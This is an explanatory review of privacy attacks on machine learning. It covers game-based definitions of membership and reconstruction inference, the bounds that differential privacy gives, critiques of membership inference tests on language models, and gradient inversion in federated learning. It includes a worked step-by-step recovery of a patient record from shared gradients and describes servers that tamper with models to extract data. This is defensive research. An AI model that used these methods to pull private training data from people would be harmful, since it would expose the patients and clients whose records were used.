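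Some attacks have changed names without changing meaning. In *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021), Suri and Evans wrote about "property inference attacks", which reveal statistics about a training set, such as the share of women in it. A few months later, in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, they called the subject "distribution inference, sometimes called property inference".

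Researchers used the term "membership inference" without agreeing on its meaning. Salem and colleagues searched the peer-reviewed papers that had cited either of two early formal treatments by August 2022, and collected every attack on training data defined as a game. Their overview lists 18 games, nine of them versions of membership inference. Some of these differ only in wording, but others differ in ways that change what a good score means. The search would miss attacks described only in prose, although Salem and colleagues wrote new games for a few of those.

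### How a game defines security

Since the 1980s, cryptographers have defined cipher security using a game between an attacker and a challenger, who holds the secret key. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, say "hold" and "sell". The challenger flips a coin to choose one, encrypts it and gives the attacker the result, and the attacker guesses which message it was. The attacker may also ask the challenger to encrypt any messages they choose. A blind guess is right half the time, so the cipher counts as secure if no attacker with feasible computing power does noticeably better.

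A cipher that always encrypts the same message in the same way fails this test, because the attacker can ask for the encryption of "sell" and check whether it matches the ciphertext he received. He learns nothing about the key, but it may be enough for him to recognise a repeated order to a stockbroker.

Privacy games work the same way, with a training algorithm in place of the cipher. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 10,000 patients with an infectious disease, and an attacker wants to know whether his neighbour was one of them. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, defined membership inference by a game that Salem and colleagues took as their running example:

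1. The challenger draws n records at random from a population D. These form the training set S.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin and calls the result b, which is 0 or 1.
3. If b is 0, the challenger picks a record z at random from S. If b is 1, the challenger draws a fresh record z from D.
4. The challenger trains a model θ on S with the training algorithm T.
5. The attacker receives T, D, n, θ and z, and guesses b.

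The attacker wins if the guess is right. Here 0 means "member", which is easy to misread. The attacker knows what the population looks like and how the hospital trains its models, and can examine the whole model, but doesn't know which patients are in S.

### The attacker's advantage

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half of these games, so a success rate of 50% means that the model leaked nothing. Yeom and colleagues therefore rescaled the success rate and called the result the advantage:

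advantage = 2 × (probability of winning) − 1

The attacker's advantage is twice his win rate minus 1, so it is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. It equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Suppose an attacker says "member" for 60% of the members and 40% of the non-members. He is right about 60% of each group, so he wins 60% of the games and his advantage is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, the same as 0.6 − 0.4.

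The baseline is different when the secret isn't a coin flip. Salem and colleagues give the general formula for advantage as (success − baseline) / (1 − baseline). If 90% of people have the common version of a gene, always guessing that version succeeds 90% of the time. An attacker who names the right version for 92% of patients therefore has an advantage of 0.02/0.10, again 0.2. The 92% success rate alone would greatly overstate how well the attack works.

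The advantage is only meaningful if the attacker gets no help from anything but the model, so step 3 draws non-members from the whole population. Some researchers exclude records already in S, which seems more natural but can help the attacker. Suppose half of all patients hand in a blank form. S almost certainly contains a blank form, so blank forms would almost never appear as non-members. An attacker could ignore the model, guess "member" only for blank forms and get an advantage of nearly 0.5. Salem and colleagues explain this problem, but elsewhere they list the choice of rule among the less important choices. Both statements are reasonable because the two rules are nearly the same when records rarely repeat.

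### What differential privacy guarantees

A training algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record, the probability of any outcome on one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability on the other. With ε = 1, that factor is about 2.72. This definition is called pure differential privacy, and a looser version adds a probability δ, usually tiny, to this bound.

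Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, used this to cap the advantage of a very strong attacker, who knows every training record but one and has two candidates for the last. Call the true positive rate TPR and the false positive rate FPR. In the pure case the proof takes four steps:

1. The verdict "member" is an outcome like any other, so TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR.
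2. The same holds for the verdict "non-member", so 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR).
3. Adding the two lines and writing A for the advantage, TPR − FPR, gives 1 + A ≤ e^ε × (1 − A).
4. Solving for A gives A ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

For ε = 1, the cap is 1.718/3.718, or about 0.46. The attacker with a 60% true positive rate and a 40% false positive rate is well within it, with a difference of 0.20, so his success would not be evidence that the hospital had broken its promise. An attacker at the cap would have a true positive rate of about 73% and a false positive rate of about 27%.

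Yeom and colleagues had proved a weaker bound of e^ε − 1, which Erlingsson and colleagues improved to 1 − e^(−ε) for pure differential privacy.

| ε | Yeom and colleagues | Erlingsson and colleagues | Humphries and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 3 | no limit | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 8 | no limit | 0.9997 | 0.9993 |

At ε = 8, even the tightest bound on attack success allows an almost perfect attack. Researchers who ran attacks on models with large values of ε usually found that the attacks did badly, and some concluded that large values were safe enough. Humphries and colleagues warned against this conclusion because nearly all of these experiments drew members and non-members from the same population.

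### Who picks the data, and what the attacker knows

Salem and colleagues reduced the literature to five basic goals and wrote a game for each.

| Game | What the attacker must do | Training data | Target record | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | say whether a record was in the training data | random | random | the population |
| Attribute inference | fill in the missing part of a record | random | random | the population and the rest of the record |
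| Reconstruction | recover a whole record | fixed in advance | random | every training record except the target |
| Property inference | say which of two populations the data came from | random | none | both populations |
| Differential privacy distinguishability | say which of two records completed the dataset | attacker's choice | attacker's choice | everything except the coin flip |

In attribute inference, the attacker's score is the difference between their success on members of the training data and on non-members. Suppose the model reveals that people on a high dose of some drug usually have a certain gene. The attacker can use this to guess the gene of anyone on the drug, including people who are not in the training data. The guess works equally well on both groups, so it gives the attacker no advantage. In the game that Salem and colleagues call model inversion, the same guess would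 count as a success. They leave open whether it is a privacy violation, and recommend choosing the game based on whether one wants to protect the people in the dataset or everyone.

For property inference, it is similarly hard to say when learning a property of a population becomes an attack, because, as Suri and Evans point out, the purpose of machine learning is to capture such statistical properties.

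The meaning of a result depends most on who picks the data. If the challenger draws the target at random, the game measures the risk to an average person. If the rules fix a particular record, it measures the risk to that person. If the attacker picks the record, it measures the worst case, since the attacker will choose someone unusual, such as the only patient over 100. The training set can be chosen in the same three ways, and an attacker who supplies part of it is carrying out a poisoning attack.

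If the parts of a game that are fixed in advance determine the right answer, the claim that no attacker can win is trivially false, because one possible attacker is a program that prints that answer. The challenger therefore has to keep something random, such as the coin flip.

The last choice is the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access receives the model itself, as in step 5. For black-box access, the challenger keeps the model and answers questions about it, and a few lines of code can limit the attacker to, say, 1,000 questions and return only the top label. The rules show exactly which attacker the researchers had in mind, which the terms "white-box" and "black-box" alone often did not.

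### Turning one attack into another

When two attacks are defined as games, a reduction can show that success at one implies success at the other. Game G₁ reduces to game G₂ if any attacker who wins G₂ with advantage A can be turned into one who wins G₁ with advantage at least c × A, for some fixed c above zero. Therefore, if no attacker can exceed an advantage of p in G₁, none can exceed p/c in G₂.

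The most useful example connects differential privacy to membership inference. Suppose Alice is good at the membership inference game, and Bob must play the distinguishability game, in which he can choose the data.

1. Bob draws a training set and two candidate records at random from the population and submits them as his choices.
2. The challenger flips a coin, adds one candidate to the training set, trains a model and gives it to Bob.
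3. Bob passes the model and the first candidate to Alice and asks whether that record is a member.
4. Bob repeats her answer as his own.

Everything Alice sees has the same probabilities as in her usual game, so she cannot tell the two apart. Bob wins exactly when she does, so c is 1. Differential privacy caps Bob's advantage at 0.46 when ε is 1, so the same cap applies to Alice, whatever method she uses.

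Other reductions are correct but nearly useless because c is tiny. A membership attack can be turned into a reconstruction attack by picking a possible record at random and testing whether it is a member. This divides the advantage by the number of possible records, which is about 10¹⁵ with 50 yes-or-no questions per patient. Salem and colleagues warn that a reduction can mislead when c is far below 1. The arrows in their diagram of the relations do not show c, so a reader cannot tell from an arrow alone whether the reduction is useful.

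A separation is an example that rules out a reduction. To show that safety from membership inference does not imply safety from reconstruction, they use a simple "model". Each of n patients has a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and training adds up these values and publishes the total.

In the membership game, the attacker sees the total and one person's digit. One digit barely changes the total, and Salem and colleagues prove that the attacker's advantage is at most 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 patients. But in the reconstruction game, the attacker knows all the other digits, so he can subtract them from the total and recover the missing one every time.

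A reconstruction attacker could recover a whole record even when a membership attacker could not tell whether it was in the training data, because the two attackers know different things. Salem and colleagues confirm this by giving the membership attacker the same knowledge as the reconstruction attacker, after which a reduction does exist. If an attacker can reconstruct the missing record closely enough with probability 0.9, he can choose whichever of two candidates is nearer to the result and get an advantage of at least 0.8.

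Property inference is separate from all the other goals, which matters for anyone relying on differential privacy. Suitable random noise in the published total hides each patient's digit, but dividing that total by the number of patients still gives a good estimate of the share with a 1. The estimate improves as the hospital adds patients. A hospital could therefore keep its privacy promise to every patient and still reveal what proportion of them have HIV.

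### A dispute about realistic membership attacks

In the standard game, members and non-members come from the same population. In the hospital example, the attacker must therefore tell members from non-members when both have the disease. The man who wonders about his neighbour has a different problem, since most neighbours don't have the disease.

Humphries and colleagues proposed a game in which the challenger trains on one population and takes the non-members from another. Standard attacks on six real datasets did considerably better in this game than in the usual set-up. In one test, for example, all members came from one health region and the non-members from the others. When a clustering algorithm separated members from non-members, attacks could perfectly distinguish the two groups even against models trained with differential privacy. Humphries and colleagues stressed that this does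 not break differential privacy, because its guarantee does not cover this game.

Salem and colleagues analysed the same game and proved that the attacker's advantage is at most the largest membership advantage within any one population plus the largest property inference advantage between any two. Differential privacy limits the membership advantage but not the property inference advantage, which comes from working out which population the hospital used.

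This is the paper's best demonstration of what the games are for, because it turns a disagreement about whether differential privacy works into a statement about which leak it stops. It also exposes a weakness in the proposed game. Non-members never come from the training population, so an attacker who calls everyone from the hospital's region a member is not penalized for misclassifying the region's healthy residents. Similar differences between members and non-members later undermined many membership tests on language models. The distinction between membership and property inference also doesn't matter to a patient whose insurer learns that he was treated at a clinic for the disease.

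### What an average hides

An attack that names 100 of the hospital's 10,000 patients with certainty and never names anyone wrongly has a true positive rate of 1% and a false positive rate of zero, so its advantage, the difference between the two rates, is 0.01. An attack with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% has an advantage of 0.2. By this measure the second attack is twenty times as serious, although it can't identify anyone with confidence.

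Carlini and colleagues had made this objection in 2022 and proposed reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. Salem and colleagues agreed that averages miss the risk to individuals, but used advantage anyway because it is easy to interpret and connects directly to differential privacy. The objection applies more to the measure than to the games, since any of their games can be scored another way.

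A fair coin can also make an attack look more precise than it would be when members are rare. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people, of whom only 100 were patients. If he flags 60 patients and 3,960 others, about 1.5% of his accusations are right. Jayaraman and colleagues had already written a version of the game with a biased coin for such cases.

*Lost in the Averages* (Guépin, Krco and colleagues, 2024) objected to step 1, where the challenger draws a new training set for every round. A hospital, for example, releases one model trained on one dataset, and a patient who stands out in that dataset may be ordinary in another. The researchers varied the random starting weights and replaced the target record with another in half of the runs, but kept the rest of the dataset fixed. They then compared each record's risk under this setup with its risk measured in the usual way.

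Their main test used 1,000 records from Adult, a standard dataset of personal records, and Synthpop, a program that generates artificial data resembling a real dataset. They scored attacks by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection, and called a record high-risk if its AUC was above 0.8. The usual method missed 94% of the high-risk records in this test and 40% of those for an image classifier trained on 10,000 pictures.

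The 94% is partly an effect of the 0.8 cut-off. The two scores typically differed by only 0.07, so many records probably fell just above the cut-off by one method and just below it by the other. But the difference exceeded 0.1 for 15% of the records and reached 0.26, which is a serious error for the people concerned. The framework of Salem and colleagues can accommodate this proposal because it already allows a fixed dataset, but the standard game in their paper has the flaw.

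Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, explained why some records are easier to detect. For a fixed target record, they proved that the best possible attacker's advantage equals the total variation distance between the output distributions with and without the record, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event.

For a "model" that publishes only the average of each column in a table, researchers found that the leakage about a record depends on a score. The score is the sum of the squared distances between the record's values and their column means, measured in standard deviations, divided by the number of records. Someone who is three standard deviations from the mean in every column scores nine times as high as someone who is one away. The result holds for averages over large tables with independent columns and does not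 carry over directly to neural networks.

### Cost, context and the missing standard game

Most of the games put no limit on the attacker's computing power. A guarantee that caps the attacker's advantage therefore holds against every attacker, but an attack that succeeds in a game may take more computation than anyone would use in practice. Guépin and colleagues, for example, trained 1,000 imitation models to prepare one kind of attack. Humphries and colleagues noted in 2020 that no membership attacks on deployed models were publicly known, which is why researchers depend on these simulations.

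The advantage also does not measure how much harm a leak does. A score of 0.2 means the same for a model trained on film ratings as for one trained on HIV tests. Salem and colleagues treat consequences as a separate question that depends on the attacker's goal and how sensitive the data is.

Although they criticize inconsistent definitions, they do not recommend a standard game, arguing that small differences between threats can lead to very different results. Instead, they advise researchers to build a game for each application from the parts the paper describes. This could produce even more variants, but readers could at least compare them line by line.

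They also hoped that games would help people in companies who must combine test results, mathematical guarantees and informal official guidance to decide whether a model complies with privacy law. Their only evidence is their own "initial experience" of such discussions, so the idea is promising but not established.

### New games since 2023

The game format has been popular in research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. For example, a patient may have a legal right to have her data erased from a hospital's model. Researchers usually check the result by running a membership attack to see whether the erased records still look like members of the training set.

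Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, pointed out that this test may score some shortcut above retraining without the records, even though retraining is the ideal form of unlearning. This can happen because the membership attack itself makes mistakes. In their game, the challenger divides the data into records to keep, records to forget and records never used. The attacker receives the unlearned model and must say whether the records it is shown were forgotten or never used.

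The evaluation averages the score over every possible division of the data. If some patient's record always looks like a member's, it will be in the forgotten group as often as in the unused group, and the error cancels out. Any attacker then has an advantage of exactly zero against full retraining. The full calculation takes too much computation in practice, so the evaluation also includes an approximation that takes less.

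Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) set a much stricter standard, modelled on the cipher game, in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* Their attacker knows the original model, the data and the records to forget, and must distinguish the unlearned model from one retrained without those records. Unlearning succeeds only if no efficient attacker can do more than negligibly better than guessing. All four published methods they tested on an image classifier failed. They also proved that methods based on differential privacy can pass, but only if the model becomes no more useful than an untrained one.

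This definition may be too strict for machine learning. Cryptographers can demand a negligible advantage because a cipher's designer can lengthen the key until the advantage is small enough, but a model has no obvious equivalent of a longer key. Salem and colleagues avoided this difficulty by stating their reductions with explicit constants. A score between 0 and 1, like that of Tu and colleagues, is probably more useful to a hospital choosing between imperfect methods.

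Salem and colleagues wrote that their games do not fit federated learning, in which several participants train a model together by sharing model updates instead of their data. A game is a sequence of steps, so it can't easily describe many parties acting at once.

In *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*, Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024) cite Salem and colleagues and simplify this setting into a game. The challenger trains the model in one place and shows the attacker the updates computed from one participant's data. A single secret variable stands for whatever the attacker wants to learn, so the same game covers four kinds of attack. They use "property inference" for inferring a trait shared by a batch of data, such as the speaker's gender in a set of recordings, and "distributional inference" for inferring the share of training records with some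 trait. Salem and colleagues had used "property inference" for what this paper calls distributional inference.

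## Privacy attacks retested: language models and federated learning

In the standard membership game, a coin flip decides whether the attacker's target is in the training data. Researchers can arrange this for a small classifier by training it themselves. Large language models cost far too much to train for an experiment, so from 2023 researchers attacked models that others had released and guessed from public information which texts those models had been trained on.

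The SaTML SoK paper *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) found that this guesswork had made many recent results impossible to interpret. In the same year, USENIX Security published two SoK papers on gradient leakage, the recovery of training data from the model updates that participants share in federated learning. One of those two teams also reran published attacks under more realistic conditions and was just as critical of them.

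### Old texts and new texts

Two groups began the practice independently. Weijia Shi and colleagues collected Wikipedia pages about events, and Meeus and several of his later co-authors collected books and academic papers. Both groups counted texts as members if they came from sources that developers commonly train on, and as non-members if they came from the same sources but appeared after the model's training data ended.

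Their attacks seemed to work well. They measured success by AUC, the probability that an attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Shi's group reported 0.88 on copyrighted books against GPT-3. At least ten new attacks followed, and their inventors tested them on these collections or similar ones.

If a model's training data ends in December 2022, a news article about the coronation of Charles III in May 2023 cannot be a member of the training set, and anyone can tell this from the date without using the model. If 90% of the newer texts mention 2023 and none of the older ones do, the rule "non-member if it mentions 2023" has an AUC of 0.95.

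An attack that does use the model can go wrong in the same way, by detecting which events the training data covered instead of which articles it contained. Many attacks look for text that the model predicts easily. The model will predict the coronation article poorly because its training data included nothing about the event. It will predict an article about the 2014 football World Cup well, even if that article was not in its training data, because it was trained on hundreds of others about the same matches.

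Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) were the first to raise this problem, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They observed that attacks scored higher as the time gap between members and non-members widened.

### A classifier that never sees the model

To measure the problem, Meeus and colleagues trained a random forest (a vote among many small decision trees) on 80% of the texts in a collection, using only how often each common word occurred in each text. They then used it to classify the remaining 20% as members or non-members. The classifier had no access to any language model.

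| Collection | Published attack | Word counts only | Words that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events) | 0.74 | 0.99 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| BookMIA (copyrighted books) | 0.88 | 0.94 | didn, wasn, upon |
| Project Gutenberg, whole books | 0.86 | 0.997 | gutenberg, ebook |
| Project Gutenberg, middle 80% | – | 0.89 | mediæval, colored |
| Academic papers | 0.68 | 0.69 | 2007, 2010 |
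| Abstracts of academic papers | – | 0.60 | github, training |
| Stack Exchange questions | – | 0.61 | magnetic, people |

Wherever both figures exist, the word counts did at least as well as the attack, although on academic papers the difference is negligible.

Removing the dates does not stop a classifier from telling members from non-members. For the Gutenberg books, Meeus had originally matched the two groups by year of first publication, between 1850 and 1910. But the boilerplate at the start and end of Project Gutenberg's files had changed over the years, so the classifier could use it to recognise newer files. Cutting off the first and last tenth of each book only lowered the score to 0.89. The books added more recently also contained fewer old spellings and fewer racial slurs.

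The high scores mean that nobody can say how much of an attack's score came from memorisation, or which of two attacks is better. They do not prove that the published attacks relied on dates or formatting, since an attack may use different signals. The problem also affects research on watermarks and on methods for making a model forget data, because other researchers had used the same collections to judge them. Meeus and three of his co-authors had helped to invent the test they were criticising, which counts in the paper's favour.

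### Four ways to restore the coin flip

The cleanest remedy is to use a model whose developers set aside part of their data at random before training. Pythia's developers did this for their family of open models, using the Pile, a large public collection of text. On the Pile's split, the word counts scored between 0.48 and 0.55, as expected if the two parts differ only by chance.

Meeus and colleagues then ran eleven attacks on the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, using six kinds of text from the Pile. All 66 scores fell between 0.47 and 0.54. One of the attacks, Shi's, scored 0.52 on Wikipedia pages, down from 0.74 on WikiMIA. The two results come from different models, so the data may not explain the whole drop, but newer attacks reported to outperform Shi's did no better.

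Random splits have a different weakness, because much of the text on the internet is repeated. Duan's team found that on average 32.5% of the seven-token sequences in the held-out Wikipedia pages also occurred in the training data, and 76.9% for computer code from GitHub. (A token is a word or part of one.) A held-out text is a poor example of a non-member if the model has seen most of it elsewhere. Duan's team therefore removed the texts with the most overlap and published the result as a dataset called MIMIR. Aggressive removal left texts so unusual that they could again be identified from word counts, with a score of 0.86 on GitHub code. Milder removal avoided this for everything except GitHub.

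Whether to remove the overlap at all is debatable. A novelist may suspect that a company trained a model on her book, but the book's famous lines are all over the web. A test without such repetition would overstate how well the attack works in her case.

**Planted sequences** avoid the overlap. The developers of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, let Meeus and others insert made-up passages into its training data 10, 100 or 1,000 times each. The researchers held out other passages from the same generator as non-members. At 10 repetitions, almost every attack was near chance. At 1,000, the best attack reached 0.70. That attack dates from 2021 and beat every attack from 2024. It compares how likely a text is under the target model and under a reference model.

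That ranking needs some caution because the reference model, LLaMA-2, also wrote the planted passages. This gave the attack an advantage it would lack on a real book, since it could measure how likely each passage was under the model that wrote it. The passages were also stranger than ordinary writing, and models memorise strange text more readily. The result is closer to a worst case than to the risk for a typical document.

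Fine-tuning a released model on a small dataset takes little enough computing that researchers can choose at random which records to include, and they can adjust how strongly the model memorises. It also reflects a real risk, since companies often fine-tune general models on medical or legal records. *Reducing the Vulnerability of Fine-tuned Language Models to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024), another SoK paper, covers only fine-tuning. But nobody knows how well results from fine-tuning carry over to the initial training on trillions of words, which is what matters in most copyright disputes.

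The developers of models such as GPT-4 offer none of these things, so researchers can only correct the results afterwards. One correction is to require an attack to score higher than a classifier that uses only word counts. On WikiMIA that classifier scores 0.99, which leaves almost no room to detect memorisation even if the model has memorised a lot. A low word-count score is not fully reassuring either, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

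Another correction borrows a method from economics that compares people just above and just below the cut-off for a welfare programme. Meeus and colleagues compared academic papers from February 2023, the last month in the OpenLLaMA model's training data, with papers from March. The word-count score fell from 0.69 to 0.53, and the attacks again did little better than guessing. The method requires a known training cut-off date and a source that publishes a great deal every month.

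For new attacks on short passages, the paper recommends using both MIMIR, without the GitHub part, and the planted sequences. For whole documents, it recommends the Pile's random split of academic papers, supplemented by the February and March papers. It also recommends that every paper report a baseline that ignores the model.

Even where the attacks the researchers tried scored near 0.5, the models may still have memorised training text. Other researchers have extracted passages of training text from language models word for word. Newer attacks use different signals. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one. *G-Drift MIA* (2026), which cites the SaTML paper, uses shifts that gradients cause in the model's internal features. Both need access to the model's internals, which most of the attacks in the retest did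 not use.

### How a gradient reveals a record

In federated learning, the attacker knows who took part in training. A central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client improves the model on its own records, and the server averages the improvements. Google has used the method for its phone keyboard, and hospitals and banks are obvious candidates.

But a hospital's update depends on its patients, and a very small model is enough to show how much the update can reveal. The model predicts the length of a hospital stay from the patient's age in decades and the number of earlier admissions. It multiplies these inputs by weights of 0.5 and 1, respectively, and adds a bias of 1.

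1. The hospital trains on one patient, aged 70 with two earlier admissions, so the inputs are 7 and 2. The model predicts 3.5 + 2 + 1 = 6.5 days. The patient actually stayed 9 days, so the error is −2.5.
2. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for each weight is the error times the matching input, which gives −17.5 and −5. The gradient for the bias is the error itself, −2.5.
3. The hospital sends these three numbers to the server.
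4. The server divides the gradients for the weights by the gradient for the bias and gets 7 and 2, the patient's age and admissions. It knows the model, so it can also work out the prediction of 6.5 and, from the error, the stay of 9 days.

The server has recovered the entire record exactly with two divisions. Suppose the hospital adds another patient, aged 40 with no earlier admissions, who stayed 2 days. The model predicts 3, so the error is 1 and this patient's gradients are 4, 0 and 1. Averaged over the two patients, the gradients are −6.75, −2.5 and −0.75. The same divisions now give an age of 90 and 3.3 earlier admissions, which match neither patient.

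Attackers have two main ways round this. One is optimisation-based gradient inversion, in which the server starts with random data, computes the gradient that data would produce, and adjusts the data until its gradient is close to the one the server received. This works on deep networks, where the data can't be recovered by simple division, but it can produce data that only resembles the original.

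The other way is for the server to send out a doctored model. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero unless the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a bias, is positive, and an example that leaves the output at zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If the server alters the model so that only one patient's record in the batch activates a particular neuron, it can again recover the record by dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient. Boenisch and colleagues altered an existing layer to do this, and Fowl and colleagues inserted a very large extra layer.

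### What the attacker needs to know

*On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by what the attacker assumes, which method it uses, and what defence it faces. Its most useful part ranks the assumptions by how easily a real server could satisfy them.

| Level | What the attacker has | Du and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the update, the model, the size and number of records | always available |
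| 1 | general knowledge, such as that neighbouring pixels are usually similar | easily available |
| 2 | data resembling the client's, enough to train an image generator | sometimes possible to approximate |
| 3 | the client's settings, such as its learning rate and batch size | usually unavailable |
| 4 | averages and variances that some networks compute for each batch | clients need not send them |
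| 5 | the ability to tamper with the model | too easy to detect |

Nearly every attacker here has white-box access, so the ranking separates them by what else they have. Some of the doubts behind the ranking were already familiar from *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, in which Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) pointed out two strong, unstated assumptions in a leading attack.

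Du and colleagues set aside Level 5, the contentious one, arguing that a client would notice a strange layer or wholesale changes to the weights. They tested only servers that follow the rules and try to learn what they can. *Hear No Evil* (2025) supports them with a detector that checks a model's parameters for suspicious statistics before the client trains it, and concludes that such attacks are not a serious threat to practical systems. However, the detector helps only if somebody runs it. The title of a paper by Garov and colleagues that Du's team cites on detection, *Hiding in Plain Sight: Disguising Data Stealing Attacks in Federated Learning*, also suggests that a careful server could make its attack less conspicuous.

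### More images, more steps

Du and colleagues varied the batch size and judged reconstructed images by LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, counting any score above 0.1 as a failure. An attack that adjusted the pixels directly scored 0.03 with batches of 5 images, 0.09 with 20 and 0.12 with 50. They concluded that attacks work for fewer than about 30 small images and struggle with larger ones. In practice, a client might train on batches of 64 images, each sixteen times as large as those in the standard test.

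They also offered a theorem that if a batch contains more unknown values than the model has parameters, some different batch produces the same gradient, so no attacker can be sure which batch is the right one. In the hospital example, the two patients have four unknown inputs, but the gradient has only three numbers. Counting unknowns is a sound rule of thumb, but the proof has a gap. It considers only slightly scaled copies of the original batch as alternatives, and having fewer equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee that one of those copies produces the same gradient.

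The theorem also doesn't explain the experimental results. ResNet-18, the network tested, has about 11 million parameters, and a small colour image has 3,072 values, so the limit would be roughly 3,600 images. The attacks failed at well under 50. The search was presumably too difficult, as Du's team acknowledges in saying that the practical limit is much lower, and a better search might succeed with more images.

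Clients in real systems also take many training steps before they send an update, so the server receives only the total change. The table gives the LPIPS scores for a client that repeats the training step on the same few images.

| Images and attack | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 images, adjusting pixels | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| 4 images, using a generator | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.198 |
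| 8 images, adjusting pixels | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.227 |
| 8 images, using a generator | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.185 |

By the team's own standard, every attack had failed by four steps, and most real clients take far more than eight. The team also derived a formula for how the error grows with each step in a fully connected network. The formula assumes an attacker who works backwards from the network's output, so it doesn't limit every attacker. If our hospital repeats its step ten times on the 70-year-old, the error changes each time, but every gradient is still some number times 7, 2 and 1. The total has the same proportions, so the server can still recover the values by division. Image networks rarely begin with a fully connected layer, so the experiments are a better guide to them than the formula.

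A client more often splits its data into several small batches and takes one step on each. Here the attacks failed after about three to six batches. Du and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the attack is significantly weaker when the attacker doesn't know the batch size and has to treat everything as a single step. After ten batches from CIFAR-10, the pixel attack scored 0.143 when the attacker knew the batch size and 0.145 when it didn't, and at some other points the attacker did slightly better without knowing it.

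The results depend heavily on the 0.1 LPIPS threshold, but LPIPS measures resemblance, which is not the same as privacy. The team illustrates this with reconstructed photographs of clocks in which the outline is clear but the time is wrong. Conversely, a poor reconstruction of a medical scan might still reveal which organ it shows.

### Training stage and network design

Du and colleagues attacked nine kinds of image network at intervals during 100 rounds of training and found that the attacks worked only early on. Against VGG-11, an older design, they failed after about 15 rounds. The team attributes this to how smoothly the gradient responds to changes in the input. In an untrained network, a slightly better guess at the input produces a slightly better gradient match, so the search can improve its guess step by step. Later in training, small changes to the guess change the match erratically.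 Clients' data is still at risk, because a client usually trains on the same records throughout, and one successful attack in the first round is enough to expose them.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next layers, help large networks learn, but they also pass more information into the gradient. Removing any one of them from ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 made the reconstructions much worse, sometimes badly enough to count as failures. Removing one near the input had the largest effect.

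Du's team tried attacking GoogleNet by matching only the gradient of one early block, which holds 2.27% of the parameters. The score improved from 0.205, a clear failure, to 0.088. An attacker can thus do much better by ignoring nearly all of the gradient, because the search becomes easier. The team treats this as advice on which parts of a network to protect. The result also suggests that their other tests, which matched whole gradients, may underestimate what a thoughtful attacker could do.

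### Simple defences

Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, and the team asked whether this routine processing also protects them. They set up 100 clients, including one victim that held only ten images and trained on them in a single step, the best case for the attacker. The four treatments were quantisation (rounding each number to a few possible values), sparsification (sending only some of the numbers), clipping (shrinking an update that is too large) and adding noise.

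Most of these defences stopped the attacks, and quantisation gave the best balance between protection and accuracy. Rounding to two bits, which allows only four values, reduced accuracy by at most 5% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Clipping had almost no effect on the attacks, even when it was severe enough to harm the model.

The hospital example suggests why. Clipping that halves the update gives −8.75, −2.5 and −1.25, and the divisions still produce 7 and 2. Rounding the original numbers to the nearest of four evenly spaced values between −17.5 and 17.5 gives −17.5, −5.83 and −5.83, and the divisions then give an age of 30 and one admission.

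Du and colleagues summed up the attacks as "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". "Easily defensible" is the weakest of these claims, because they counted a defence as acceptable even if it reduced accuracy by up to 30%, a loss few hospitals would accept. Zhang, citing their paper, adds that quantisation and sparsification need careful tuning for each system. Yue and colleagues had reported in 2023 that clipping and compression do not stop gradient inversion. Du's team acknowledges the apparent contradiction and included Yue's attack among the three it tested.

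The retests did not include the attack from *Learning to Invert* (2022), which trains a separate model to turn gradients back into data. The paper presents the attack as adaptable to pruned and compressed gradients. For example, an attacker who knows that a hospital rounds its updates can train the model on rounded updates. A defence that seems to work against older attacks therefore still needs testing against this one.

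### Two teams, one subject

The other SoK paper at the symposium, *Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025), came from the University of Salerno. It also starts with threat models and bases its taxonomy of attacks on them. It reviews defences and collects the measures that researchers use, some to judge a finished reconstruction and others to estimate a model's vulnerability before an attack. Its conclusions come from an analysis of the literature, whereas most of Du's paper consists of new experiments.

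The two teams agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both define the attacker by knowledge and capability, and both want to predict a model's vulnerability in advance, for which Du's team proposed a smoothness score. They also agree about batch size. Zhang cites the Salerno paper for the point that the attacks are often strongest when a batch contains a single example, as one would expect from Du's experiments.

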